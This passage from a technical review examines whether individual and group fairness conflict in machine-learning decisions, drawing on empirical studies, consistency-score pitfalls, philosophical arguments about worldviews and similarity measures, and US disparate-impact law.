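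#### Combining individual fairness with ordinary group fairness

*Bridging the Fairness Divide* (2024) combines group fairness with individual fairness *within* groups. Dwork and colleagues similarly relaxed the Lipschitz condition between groups for fair affirmative action. Among the six applicants, averaging by rank meets these two demands because it achieves parity and leaves the distances within each group unchanged. But the method no longer protects the two applicants at 0.4 from unequal treatment.

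Newer work extends joint fairness to other tasks on graphs. *Fair Graph U-Net* (2025) deals with pooling, in which a network summarizes many nodes into an overall view of the graph. Pooling can increase the differences between groups and isolate the groups from each other. *FairGC* (2026) sorts nodes into clusters without using labels and adopts GUIDE's goal of equal individual fairness across groups.

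### When only some similarities are known

Most of these methods require a measure of similarity for every pair of people. A million people form about 500 billion pairs, far too many for experts to judge. *FairExpand* starts with a small set of known similarities and spreads them through the graph in two alternating steps.

1. Train the embeddings to predict well while keeping people with known similarities close together, using InFoRM's sum.
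2. Use the new embeddings to predict which other pairs are similar, add some of those pairs to the known ones, and return to the first step.

The second step is difficult because a missing judgement does not mean that two people are different. *FairExpand* therefore treats the known pairs as positive examples and all others as undecided. When few pairs are known, the predictor tends to add links only among people who already have links. To reach other people, the method picks a fraction ε of the new pairs at random. If it adds 100 pairs with ε = 0.1, it takes the 90 most probable and 10 at random.

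In tests on six graphs, *FairExpand* improved individual fairness and kept accuracy high, but its guesses carry some risk. The predictor judges similarity partly from the previous round's embeddings, so an early mistake can reinforce itself. If two people are wrongly placed close together, they look similar, and the next round pulls them closer. The random pairs are not based on any evidence.

*FairExpand* has no group term, but the missing judgements matter for groups too. If experts mostly compare people within the same group, the first round does little to make the encoder treat similar people from different groups alike. Adding GUIDE's group term wouldn't necessarily reveal this problem, because the term equalizes fairness only across pairs known or predicted to be similar.

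## Do experiments show one kind of fairness being traded for the other?

In some experiments, correcting for group fairness made the treatment of similar people less even, while in others both kinds of fairness improved. The results differ partly because of the data and models, and partly because of how fairness is measured. Under the usual consistency score, the same decisions can count as fair or unfair depending on the score's settings.

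### A trade-off in speech recognition

Chien and Lee (2024), in *An Investigation of Group versus Individual Fairness*, studied software that detects emotions in recorded speech. The software learns from raters' labels, which mark each recording as neutral, happy, angry or sad. Men and women sometimes hear the same recording differently, so the groups are defined by the raters' gender, not the speakers'.

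They used two collections: IEMOCAP, which has 5,618 recordings of acted dialogue in these four categories and six raters, and BIIC-Podcast, which has 61,469 recordings in Taiwanese Mandarin and 89 raters. The most common rating becomes the official label. Where the men and women disagreed about a recording in IEMOCAP, the official label matched the men's choice 68 percent of the time, although four of the six raters were women.

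The detectors start from wav2vec 2.0, a pretrained speech network that turns each recording into 768 numbers. Chien and Lee then trained a model to recognize emotions, using an adversary and a penalty on the distance between the groups to hide the raters' gender. They measured group fairness with a parity score, where 0 is ideal, and individual fairness with a consistency score based on 20 neighbours, where 1 is ideal.

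In one experiment, Chien and Lee varied the share of disputed recordings used to train the adversary, from none to all. As the share rose, parity tended to improve and consistency tended to fall, most sharply above 70 percent. Consistency generally changed by less than 4 percent on IEMOCAP but by up to about 20 percent on BIIC-Podcast. They attribute the difference to BIIC-Podcast's larger and more varied pool of raters.

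In another experiment, they sorted the disputed recordings into quarters by Wasserstein distance and trained the model to bring the groups together on each quarter. The table compares the quarters with the smallest and largest distances.

| Collection | Emotion | Parity score, smallest / largest distances | Consistency, smallest / largest distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | Neutral | 0.358 / 0.353 | 0.672 / 0.632 |
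| IEMOCAP | Happy | 0.138 / 0.137 | 0.577 / 0.569 |
| IEMOCAP | Angry | 0.211 / 0.192 | 0.702 / 0.624 |
| IEMOCAP | Sad | 0.168 / 0.142 | 0.606 / 0.573 |
| BIIC-Podcast | Neutral | 0.426 / 0.402 | 0.675 / 0.508 |
| BIIC-Podcast | Happy | 0.382 / 0.354 | 0.682 / 0.632 |
| BIIC-Podcast | Angry | 0.354 / 0.282 | 0.576 / 0.529 |
| BIIC-Podcast | Sad | 0.274 / 0.252 | 0.668 / 0.634 |

In all eight rows, the quarter with the largest distances had better parity and worse consistency. This fits the theorem of Dwork and colleagues, since an encoder has to move people further when the groups are far apart. But the loss in consistency relative to the gain in parity varied a lot. For neutral speech in the podcasts, parity was 0.024 better and consistency was 0.167 worse. For angry speech, parity was 0.072 better and consistency was 0.047 worse.

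Each quarter contains different recordings, which weakens the comparison. Those with large distances may be harder to judge, which could lower consistency under any model. Chien and Lee report neither accuracy figures nor a range over repeated runs, and a change from 0.138 to 0.137 could easily be noise. They say their consistency score compares the embedding with the raters among the nearest neighbours. If they looked for neighbours in the new embeddings, the training changed who counted as similar as well as how the model treated them.

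### Chances that jump at a threshold

Group corrections can also treat similar people within one group differently. Hardt and colleagues' method for equalized odds sets two score thresholds for each group. It accepts everyone above the upper threshold, rejects everyone below the lower threshold, and accepts people in between at random, all with the same fixed probability. Randomizing lets a group reach combinations of error rates that no single threshold can produce, so every group can match the error rates of the group whose scores predict worst.

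*Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2023) examines what this does to loan applicants, using American credit scores from 2003. White applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 both had a 50 percent chance of a loan, although the one at 25 was 6.6 times as likely to default. An applicant at 24.5 had no chance, despite only being 1.03 times as likely to default as the one at 25. The Lipschitz condition fails at such a jump for every constant.

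They fix this by replacing the jump with a curve that rises between the thresholds and has the same average height. If the thresholds are 20 and 40 and the fixed chance is 0.25, the simplest curve rises in a straight line from 0 at a score of 20 to 0.25 at 35, then in a steeper line to 1 at 40. Its average between the thresholds is still 0.25, but one extra point now adds at most 0.15 to anyone's chance.

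This sacrificed almost no accuracy or group fairness. With one threshold per group, set for accuracy, the equalized odds gap was 0.28. Hardt and colleagues' lottery and all the curves reduced it to below 0.0002, and the curves' accuracy for each group stayed within 0.02 percentage points of the lottery's. Small and colleagues found much the same on COMPAS, where they divided defendants into four groups by race and sex.

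The gain for individuals was uneven, however. With the gentlest curve, an extra point raised a white applicant's chance by at most 2.7 percentage points and a Black applicant's by at most 9.2. With the steepest curve for Black applicants, the maximum was 41.6. Hispanic applicants gained nothing. Their scores were the least informative and set the error rates that the other groups had to match, so they still faced a single threshold at 30, the sharpest jump of any group. For the same reason, African-American men faced a single threshold at 48 on COMPAS.

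Small and colleagues also count people as similar only if they belong to the same group, so two applicants with the same score but different races can have different chances without this counting as a violation. The experiment shows that equalized odds can be met while still treating similar people similarly *within* most groups, which is a much easier goal than the one in the speech study.

### Equally accurate models that disagree about a person

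Training a model also involves chance. Two versions of the same model trained with different random seeds may be equally accurate and still disagree about particular people. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) asked in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* whether corrections for group fairness make such disagreements more common.

Researchers trained ten versions of each model and applied several published corrections. One dataset covered 50,000 Brazilian students, with race as the sensitive attribute and a humanities exam score as the target. The corrections cut the equalized odds gap, averaged over the two error types, from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell from 67 to 66 percent. But in one test on student performance, the corrected versions gave the same prediction for roughly half of the students, and for 20 percent of students the prediction was comparable to a coin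 flip.

Not every correction did this. Two of them reduced disagreement for the half of the Brazilian students with the least disagreement and greatly increased it for the other half. With a third, the versions agreed about 90 percent of students. On data about American high school students, Long and colleagues found that strictly corrected models disagreed with one another about as much as loosely corrected ones.

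An extra requirement can leave more room for disagreement, as the six loan applicants show. When the bank must give everyone a definite answer, the cut-off at 0.5 is more profitable than any other rule. When it must also accept the same number from each group, accepting the top two in each ties for most profitable with accepting only the top one. The applicant at 0.6 in group A and the one at 0.4 in group B get loans only under the first of these rules, and the bank has no business reason to prefer either rule.

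Long and colleagues give a similar example with equalized odds and prove how widely such models can disagree. If each of m models is wrong about a share ε of every group, up to a share mε of all people can receive conflicting predictions. Twenty models that are each wrong about 5 percent of every group could therefore give every person conflicting predictions, even though each model is equally accurate for all groups.

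Long and colleagues propose averaging the predictions of several models as a remedy. When each average combined 30 models on the Brazilian data, or 17 on the American data, the averages disagreed with each other no more than the uncorrected models had. The group gap stayed small in these tests, although the researchers could not prove that it always will. Training 30 models also takes about 30 times as much computation as training one.

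These results do not measure whether similar people receive similar decisions. Ten models can disagree about an applicant even if each treats that applicant exactly like the applicant's nearest neighbours, and they can agree with one another while all accepting one of two identical applicants and rejecting the other. The study shows that group corrections can harm individuals in a way that accuracy and group gaps do not reveal, but this harm is separate from a violation of the Lipschitz condition.

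Some researchers have used disagreements between models to improve group fairness. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites a study by Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi in which correcting only the cases that competing models disputed effectively removed the bias. It also cites work by Cooper and colleagues in which fairness improved noticeably when the system declined to make its most uncertain predictions. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) also uses agreement between models to decide when to make a prediction. Someone must still decide the cases left without a prediction, and that person may be no more consistent than the models.

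### Searching along a frontier of group losses

Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, approach the question from the accuracy side. They consider only models for which no group's prediction loss can fall without another's rising. With two groups, training such a model means minimizing

λ · loss in group A + (1 − λ) · loss in group B

for some λ between 0 and 1. Their method, BADR, solves two problems at once. The inner problem trains the model for a given λ, and the outer problem adjusts λ to minimize whatever measure of unfairness the user has chosen.

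Tanji and colleagues traced unfairness measures, including one for individual fairness, along this frontier and found that the curves could have several low points. Shifting weight towards one group could therefore make unfairness rise, fall and rise again. Common weightings, such as equal weights for all groups, did not reach the lowest point in any of the cases they plotted.

They then tested BADR on 102 samples of US census data, with men and women as the groups. Choosing λ for individual fairness gave an average unfairness of 0.295, compared with 0.343 for equal weights and 0.337 for a method that protects the worst-off group. Accuracy was 76.4 percent for equal weights and 76.3 percent for the other two. Compared with equal weights, a 14 percent reduction in unfairness is well worth the loss of 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. However, in a broader test that used only employment data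 and divided people into groups in many different ways, equal weights did about as well as BADR on individual fairness, so the benefit seems to depend on the task and the groups.

When Tanji and colleagues added a penalty for individual unfairness to an ordinary training loss, the resulting models were no longer on the frontier, so one group's predictions could have been improved without worsening the other's. Most published joint methods use this kind of penalty and may have the same problem. Being off the frontier may be acceptable, though, because such a model may treat similar people more alike than any model on it.

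BADR minimizes one measure at a time. Its experiment shows that individual unfairness can fall with little loss of accuracy, but the results do not include the parity gap of the models it chose for individual fairness, so they do not show how parity changed.

### Why both kinds sometimes improve together

The example of the six applicants can give either result, depending on where the bank starts. Suppose the bank switches from a cut-off at 0.5 to accepting each applicant with a probability equal to their score. The parity gap falls from 1/3 to 0.2 and the Lipschitz condition holds, so both kinds of fairness improve. If the bank then averages the scores by rank, the gap falls to zero, but the two applicants at 0.4 receive different chances of acceptance. A researcher who measured only one of these changes would report agreement or conflict between the two goals, depending on which change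 it was.

The first change cuts the bank's profit by more than half, so accuracy is traded for the improvement in both kinds of fairness, much as it was for iFair on the Adult dataset.

The table sets several experiments side by side.

| Experiment | Who counts as similar | Result for groups | Result for individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chien and Lee, speech | Nearest neighbours | Better | Worse |
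| Lahoti and colleagues, job rankings with quotas | People with similar records | Better | Worse |
| Lahoti and colleagues, iFair classifiers | People with similar records | Better | Better, with weaker predictions |
| Han and colleagues, effect of the alignment loss | A person and their counterpart in the other group | Slightly better | Slightly better |
| Small and colleagues, credit scores | People in the same group with similar scores | Nearly unchanged | Better for most groups |

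Whether experiments show a trade-off depends in large part on how they measure similarity. The quotas and the speech model improved group fairness but treated people with similar records less alike. When similarity meant holding a similar position in one's own group, or was measured only within a group, there was little or no conflict.

The difference in base rates between groups also matters. On German Credit, the two age groups have similar base rates, so parity is easy to reach, while on Adult a method has to close a much larger gap. Liu and Wong's small gains in both kinds of fairness on German Credit are therefore weak evidence that the two goals are compatible in general.

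Biased labels could also create a conflict that better data would remove. Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe work on "accurate fairness", which requires individual treatment to agree with the true outcomes. On that view, some trade-offs come from prejudice in the data and are not mathematically necessary. Testing this would require outcomes free of that prejudice, which the usual datasets do not contain.

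### Testing the consistency score

A lottery gets both a perfect consistency score and a parity gap of zero, so researchers need to compare models at equal accuracy, as Liu and Wong did.

Other problems remain even when accuracy is equal. The table gives the scores of four rules, calculated with one neighbour, five neighbours, and one neighbour from the applicant's own group. When two equally near neighbours have different predictions, the calculation uses the average of those predictions.

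| Rule | Parity gap | One neighbour | Five neighbours | One neighbour, own group only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give everyone 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cut-off at 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Accept by score | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Average by rank | 0 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

With one neighbour, the cut-off looks perfectly fair. Each applicant's nearest neighbour happens to be on the same side of it, so the fairness measure misses the jump between 0.4 and 0.6. Accepting by score does worse on this measure, even though it satisfies the Lipschitz condition, which the cut-off violates.

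With five neighbours, the order of the last three rules reverses. Everyone is compared with everyone else, and averaging by rank does better than accepting by score because it keeps the chances within a narrower range. It still gives the two applicants at 0.4 different chances, but that pair now has little effect on the result. A real study would not use five neighbours for six people, but the same effect can occur in sparse data or in a small minority, where the 20 nearest records may not be very near.

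The last column shows the results when the neighbours all come from one group, which can easily happen if the features include the group or something closely tied to it. Accepting by score and averaging by rank get the same result here, because the individual fairness measure never compares the two applicants at 0.4. A researcher who left the sensitive attribute among the features could wrongly conclude that the group correction had not reduced individual fairness.

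The formula also varies. AIF360, an open-source toolkit for measuring bias, compares each person's prediction with the average of their neighbours' predictions, so differences in opposite directions cancel out. It uses five neighbours by default. If someone has a predicted chance of 0.5 and their two neighbours have chances of 0 and 1, this formula gives an inconsistency of 0, while the version from Lahoti and colleagues gives 0.5. For acceptance by score with five neighbours, the toolkit's formula gives a consistency of 0.80 instead of 0.75.

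An older page of AIF360's documentation gives a consistency formula that adds up the neighbours' predictions without averaging them, much like the one in Zemel and colleagues' paper. With five neighbours, rejecting everyone would score 1 and accepting everyone would score 0.2, although both rules treat everyone the same. Consistency scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless each paper gives the formula, the features and the number of neighbours.

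### Measures that keep sight of each person

*On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) reports two objections to the score from Waller and colleagues (2025): averaging can hide unfairness to individuals, and the score is sensitive to the distance used. The paper still uses the score because it is simple. Waller and colleagues instead report a separate figure for each person, the difference between that person's prediction and the average among their neighbours. An auditor can then see whether an average of 0.95 comes from small differences for everyone or large differences for a few people.

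*Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) weights neighbours by similarity, so a near neighbour counts more than a distant one. This reduces the problem in the five-neighbour column, where the applicant at 0.8 counted as much as someone with an identical score when judging the applicant at 0.4. The method also penalises differences between neighbours' predictions during training. Even with the weighting, a constant predictor has no such differences, so accuracy still needs to be checked.

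*Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* applies all three of its individual measures only to nearest neighbours, because Adult alone has about 1.2 billion pairs of people. This requires choosing a number of neighbours, and the worst-case measure may miss the true worst case if it lies outside those pairs.

In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) argue that it should always be possible to demonstrate a violation of individual fairness by pointing to how a small set of people were treated. Two people are enough to show a violation of the Lipschitz condition. No small set can show a violation of parity, because adding other people to the data can make the acceptance rates equal again. They also want a measure that identifies who was treated worse, which the size of the difference between two predictions doesn't show.

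This leads to several ways of comparing imperfect rules, which can give very different results. Suppose 100 similar people apply for a loan and the bank accepts one. The rule is very unfair if measured by the share of applicants who did worse than someone similar, which is 99 percent, but almost fair if measured by how many decisions must change to make it consistent, which is one. That change would be to reject the successful applicant, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that the original rule was better for that person and no worse for anyone else.

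Their scores can also be computed separately for each group. Suppose the bank accepts the top two applicants in each group, and only applicants with equal scores count as similar. The parity gap is zero, but the applicant who scored 0.4 in group A is rejected while the one who scored 0.4 in group B is accepted. A third of group A is therefore treated worse than a similar applicant, and nobody in group B is. Reporting this figure for each group would show which group a correction disadvantages and by how much.

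Ben-David and colleagues also suggest a requirement that does not depend on a Lipschitz constant. If a bank accepts several people, it should accept anyone whose record lies between theirs, provided it is known whether higher values in each column are better or worse, as with a credit score. When extended to chances of acceptance, this requirement rules out the group-blind rule that satisfied both parity and the Lipschitz condition. That rule gave applicants at 0.2 and 0.6 chances of 0.5 and 0.6, but gave those at 0.4 a chance of only 0.4. Ben-David and colleagues do not test these ideas on data.

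In recommender systems, individual fairness means that similar users get similarly good recommendations, though not necessarily the same items. *Measuring Individual User Fairness* (2026) requires the difference in recommendation quality between two users to be no larger than the distance between their profiles. Researchers interviewed by Women in AI say that studies of recommender systems rarely measure both individual and group fairness.

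### A small and narrow set of studies

Benítez-Peña and colleagues searched the Web of Science, the IEEE library and arXiv for work on both kinds of fairness for their February 2026 survey. Many of the papers they found mentioned both in the introduction but pursued only one. The survey's tables list only sixteen works that treat the two together, including one by Long and colleagues that does not compare similar people and one by Small and colleagues that compares them only within groups. Even fewer experiments test parity against equal treatment across groups.

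Many of the experiments use the same datasets. In Benítez-Peña and colleagues' table of sixteen works, Adult and German Credit each appear in nine and COMPAS in eight. Of the fifteen works with a dataset listed, thirteen use at least one of these three. Benítez-Peña and colleagues state that each of the three appears in about 20 percent of the studies, but that figure fits their table only as a share of all uses of datasets.

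Only one of the sixteen used images, and none used text. The speech study is not on the list, but it gives some idea of what may change with such data. A regulator can read the columns in a table of loan applicants and argue about which ones should count. Distances between wav2vec 2.0 embeddings, however, depend on what a network learned from other recordings, and nobody chose them as a standard of fairness. A consistency score based on them may measure similarity of voice or recording quality as much as similarity of emotion.

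Only nine of the sixteen works come with public code, so other researchers can't easily check many of the results. Benítez-Peña and colleagues found that just one of the works systematically analyzes the trade-offs between fairness, accuracy and computation. They add that most of the methods require everyone's sensitive attribute during training, which companies rarely have in practice.

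## Is the conflict in the measures or in the values behind them?

Researchers found little conflict between individual and group fairness when they compared people by their positions within their own groups. Binns goes further, arguing that the two demands don't conflict in principle. He says the clash appears when a decision-maker combines measures that rest on different beliefs about why the groups are unequal.

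### One principle, two kinds of measure

Binns starts from the usual association of individual fairness with Aristotle's maxim that like cases should be treated alike, and of group fairness with egalitarianism. But the maxim gives no guidance until someone decides which features make two cases alike. A man and a woman with the same qualifications are alike only if we ignore their sex, and consistency alone is no reason to ignore it.

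Egalitarian values can shape how a similarity measure compares individuals. Binns mostly uses luck egalitarianism, which holds that people may end up worse off because of their choices but not because of bad luck. If two applicants have the same exam score but one took the exam in a second language, a luck egalitarian policymaker can design the measure to treat that applicant as the stronger of the two. The policymaker then pursues an egalitarian aim by comparing individuals, without any rule about group rates.

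His main example is a college admissions panel facing two groups with different SAT scores. If the panel concludes that adversity lowers the disadvantaged group's scores by an average of 100 points, it could require parity or treat a disadvantaged applicant with 1,500 points as similar to another applicant with 1,600. If it concludes instead that the higher-scoring group studies harder, it could compare raw scores or require equal calibration, which means that among people given the same predicted chance of success, the same share succeed in each group. Calibration allows acceptance rates to differ.

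| Why the groups differ | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Raw similarity | Equal calibration |
| Unjust structures | Similarity adjusted for group | Statistical parity |

The measures within each row are compatible. The familiar conflict arises between raw similarity and parity because they are in different rows, and adjusted similarity conflicts with equal calibration for the same reason. Two group measures can also conflict, as equal false positive rates and equal calibration did in the COMPAS dispute. Binns concludes that the disagreement is between worldviews, and that individual and group measures can each express either worldview.

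He also considers people who prefer individual fairness because they want to be judged as individuals. A model with a similarity measure doesn't do this, because it gives the same prediction to everyone with the same features. It still generalizes from earlier people to later ones, only in smaller groups. Anyone who objects to generalization therefore has a reason to object to the model itself.

### True qualities and recorded data

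*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) had already expressed these worldviews mathematically. It separates people's true qualities, called the construct space, from the recorded data, called the observed space. An employer may want to know how well applicants understand the job, for example, but only have their years of experience. Individual fairness depends on how similar people truly are, which nobody can observe directly, so the decision-maker has to assume something about how the recorded data relates to people's true qualities.

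Friedler and colleagues describe two such assumptions:

- **What you see is what you get.** For every pair of people, the distance between their records is within a small margin, such as 0.01, of the distance between their true qualities.
- **We're all equal.** The earth mover's distance between any two groups' true qualities is close to zero, so large differences in the records come from distortion.

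*Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) points out that these assumptions contradict each other whenever the recorded data differ between groups. The data usually can't show which assumption is right. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of a group whose members are more likely than others to be arrested for the same crime. Their recorded reoffending rate would be higher than their true rate, but checking this would require knowing how many people actually reoffended.

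The six loan applicants show how each assumption affects the similarity measure. For the equality assumption, suppose the records understate every score in group B by 0.2.

| | Scores taken at face value | Groups truly equal |
|---|---|---|
| True scores in group B | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 |
| Distance between the two applicants recorded at 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Distance between 0.4 in group A and 0.2 in group B | 0.2 | 0 |
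| Largest parity gap under the Lipschitz condition | 0.2 | 0 |
| Accept by recorded score | Individually fair | Individually unfair |
| Average by rank | Individually unfair | Individually fair |

The bank makes the same decisions in both columns. Only the belief about group B changes, and that reverses the judgment of each rule. If the groups are truly equal, parity and the Lipschitz condition no longer conflict.

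However, the right-hand column requires more than equality between groups. True scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 for the applicants recorded at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 would also make the groups equal, but they would reverse the order within group B. The equality assumption therefore supports parity but does not determine which individuals are alike. To determine that, the bank must also assume that the records distort comparisons between groups much more than comparisons within them, a pattern Friedler and colleagues call structural bias.

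A guarantee can be proved under each assumption. When records are accurate, a rule that preserves the distances between them treats truly similar people similarly, and the rule's errors add to those in the records. When groups are truly equal, a rule that satisfies parity adds no distortion between them. Each rule fails when its assumption is false. If group A is more likely to repay, parity gives its members worse decisions than it gives equally reliable members of group B. If the records exaggerate the difference between the groups, a rule that preserves distances reproduces that exaggeration in its decisions.

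Friedler and colleagues conclude that individual fairness works only if the data can be trusted to describe people accurately. Binns disagrees, but their positions are close. Friedler and colleagues' individual rules preserve distances between records, whereas Binns's adjusted measure tries to estimate the distances between people's true qualities.

### What the theorems leave unresolved

Binns's argument is compatible with the theorems because the theorems take the similarity measure as given. Once the bank adds 0.2 to group B's scores, the earth mover's distance between the groups is zero. The conflict that Xu and Strohmer proved also disappears, because people in different groups with the same original prediction no longer count as alike.

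The argument gives a less clear-cut answer when a difference has several causes, as most do. Binns describes his two cases as ends of a spectrum. Suppose half of the 0.2 difference is distortion and half reflects choices for which the bank holds people responsible. Group B's adjusted scores are then 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the earth mover's distance is 0.1. More generally, if a share s of the difference is distortion, the Lipschitz condition allows a gap of up to 0.2(1 − s). A bank that believes this has no reason of its own to insist on full parity. But if a regulator requires parity, the conflict returns, and the bank has to treat differently some people whom it considers alike.

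Adding a fixed number of points also equalizes only the averages, so groups whose scores are spread differently remain some distance apart.

Changing the similarity measure also doesn't remove the loss in accuracy, because Zhao and Gordon's lower bound on the error rates depends on the groups' base rates and doesn't involve similarity. The table shows the bank's expected profit under two rules, depending on which scores are the true chances of repayment.

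| Rule | Recorded scores are true | Group B's true scores are 0.2 higher |
|---|---|---|
| Accept by recorded score | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Add 0.2 in group B, then accept by score | 0.16 | 0.52 |

If the bank acts on the wrong belief, it loses 0.06 in either case. Here the bank could eventually find out which belief is right, because group B's borrowers would repay more often than their recorded scores predict.

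Better repayment data would not settle every case. In Binns's lending example, women have worse records than men for two reasons. Clerks are more lenient with men who pay late, and women are more likely to be single parents with unpredictable expenses. The clerks' leniency distorts the records, so correcting for it should improve the bank's predictions. A single parent's unexpected expenses may really cause missed payments, so adjusting for them costs the bank money. Binns would adjust for both because he considers both unjust.

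Friedler and colleagues allow for this second kind of adjustment, noting that "we're all equal" can also mean that groups *should* be treated as equal, because their differences come from circumstances such as a poor neighbourhood school. They use one axiom for both readings because the mathematics is the same, but the effect on the bank's finances would differ. Under the moral reading, someone has to pay for the adjustment, and agreeing on the causes of inequality doesn't settle whether the bank, its other customers or the state should do so.

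### Fleisher's case against relying on similarity

Fleisher argues that individual fairness cannot define fairness, because the similarity measure it relies on already contains the moral judgements that a definition should supply. He imagines two college applicants with nearly identical records, one from a less wealthy family. The distance between them is 0.01, but the system gives them chances of 0.9 and 0.7. This violates the Lipschitz condition, and so counts as unfair, but only because someone had already decided that family wealth shouldn't count.

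Treating people similarly can also be unfair, as in Fleisher's example of a college that rejects everyone. In another of his examples, the designers of a system for predicting reoffending raise everyone's risk score by the same large amount without justification. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2022) discusses both cases and notes that Fleisher doesn't specifically address whether they amount to discrimination. Parity has the same problem, because both requirements compare people with one another and can't detect an error that affects everyone equally.

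His other objections concern how the measure is constructed. A measure learned from human judgments may also encode the judges' implicit biases. These errors are systematic, so adding more judges with the same bias does not average the errors out.

Some values may also have no common scale. Suppose a college can't choose between a gifted violinist and a gifted chemist. If the two were exactly equal, raising the chemist's SAT score by ten points would settle the choice, but often it wouldn't. Fleisher concludes from such cases that a distance between people is impossible for many tasks. A distance doesn't have to rank the two applicants, which weakens the objection somewhat. But it does have to specify how much musical talent offsets a given difference in chemistry, and the college may have no defensible answer.

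One reply is that a decision-maker can't avoid such judgements, and that a public measure is better than a hidden one. Averaging by rank treats the applicant at 0.2 in group B like the one at 0.4 in group A, even if the bank never says they are equally deserving. If the bank publishes the comparison, a rejected applicant can dispute it. Dwork and colleagues wanted the measure to be open to revision for this reason, and Friedler and colleagues ask researchers to state their value assumptions.

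This is a good reply to the charge of circularity, at least for people who want a practical safeguard and not a definition. Fleisher himself accepts individual fairness as one tool among several. It is a less convincing answer to his worries about bias and incommensurable values. Publication may help people notice a biased judge, but it doesn't settle how the college should weigh music against chemistry. Most applicants would also find it hard to contest a published matrix of learned weights. Binns also questions whether the organization making these assumptions should have that power at all. He thinks that in some cases the only viable option may be not to use the system.

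### Tying similar treatment to correct labels

Li, Wu and Su (2022), in *Accurate Fairness*, avoid most of these choices by using a narrow definition of similarity. Two people are similar only if they differ in nothing but their sensitive attributes. Write x for a person's other attributes, a for their sensitive attribute, y for their true label and f for the classifier. For every possible value a′ of the sensitive attribute, accurate fairness requires

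D(y, f(x, a′)) ≤ K · d((x, a), (x, a′))

where D is the distance between outcomes, d is the distance between people and K is a fixed number. When a′ is the person's actual attribute, the right-hand side is zero, so the prediction must be correct. For the other values, the prediction must stay close to the same correct label. Since f(x, a) equals y, the Lipschitz condition between a person and their counterparts follows immediately.

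Li and colleagues also prove that the strictest version, in which every counterpart must receive exactly the correct label, implies statistical parity. But this holds only in a population where each person appears once with every possible sensitive attribute and has the same label each time. The groups in such a population have identical records and base rates, so individual and group fairness do not conflict. In real data such as Adult, base rates differ between groups, so correct predictions for everyone would violate parity.

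The definition is also hard to apply when outcomes depend partly on chance. Suppose the applicant at 0.4 in group A repays and the one at 0.4 in group B defaults. Accuracy requires opposite predictions for them, while similar treatment requires each prediction to be close to the other person's label. If the measure ignores group membership, d is zero and no classifier can satisfy both. If d is above zero and K is large enough, the bank can satisfy the definition by accepting one applicant and rejecting the other, so the definition doesn't give either of them much protection.

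Li and colleagues train a model on each person together with all their counterparts, give the counterparts that person's label, and penalize violations. Across Adult, German Credit and COMPAS, they report average accuracy 8 to 14 percent higher than with competing methods for reducing bias, and individual fairness 1 to 9 percent higher. They also used data from the travel company Ctrip to test whether customers who pay the same price for the same room get the same service recommendations, whatever their spending habits. The method treated 93 percent of customers fairly, more than twice the share for ordinary models.

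These results depend on correct labels. Li and colleagues acknowledge that labels may favour privileged applicants because of past practices. Suppose a prejudiced clerk marked a reliable woman as a bad risk. Accurate fairness then requires the model to reject her, and pushes it to reject a man with the same record too.

If the labels are biased, the method would need either outcomes recorded without the prejudice or a correction for it. A bank could get better outcome data by lending to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and recording who repays. That would reveal mistaken refusals but not remove differences in treatment after the loan, such as the clerks' leniency towards men. A correction requires an assumption about how far the labels distort the truth, which brings back the dispute between the worldviews. The other attributes also have to be accurate. Fleisher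 criticizes a related method on these grounds, since requiring the same result whenever only the sensitive attribute changes rules out corrective affirmative action.

### The legal position in the United States

US employment law contains both sides of this dispute. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits disparate treatment, treating people differently because of their race, sex or certain other attributes. Since *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), courts have also applied it to disparate impact, where a neutral rule such as a test disadvantages one group. An employer can defend the rule as job-related and necessary, but still loses if it refused an equally effective alternative that disadvantaged the group less.

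Correcting an unequal effect can itself be disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court ruled against New Haven because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) moves the federal government's position further towards equal treatment. In this opinion of 9 June, the office told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) that its disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions based on race. The office would limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and it presumes that aptitude tests and SAT scores are job-related.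 In effect, employers may take scores at face value unless a claimant can show otherwise.

The opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Private and state-law claims remain possible, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate Constitution* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines.

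For an employer, the riskiest encoders use the sensitive attribute when encoding an applicant, as averaging by rank does, because this can amount to disparate treatment. Removing the attribute at that stage may not be enough, because the Office of Legal Counsel argues that even race-neutral actions are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to change the racial balance. This could include training an encoder against an adversary to hide race, although its producer might answer that the purpose is to prevent discrimination. iFair is easier to reconcile with the office's reasoning because it has no parity term. The office's opinion does not address age discrimination, and Title VII does not cover loans.

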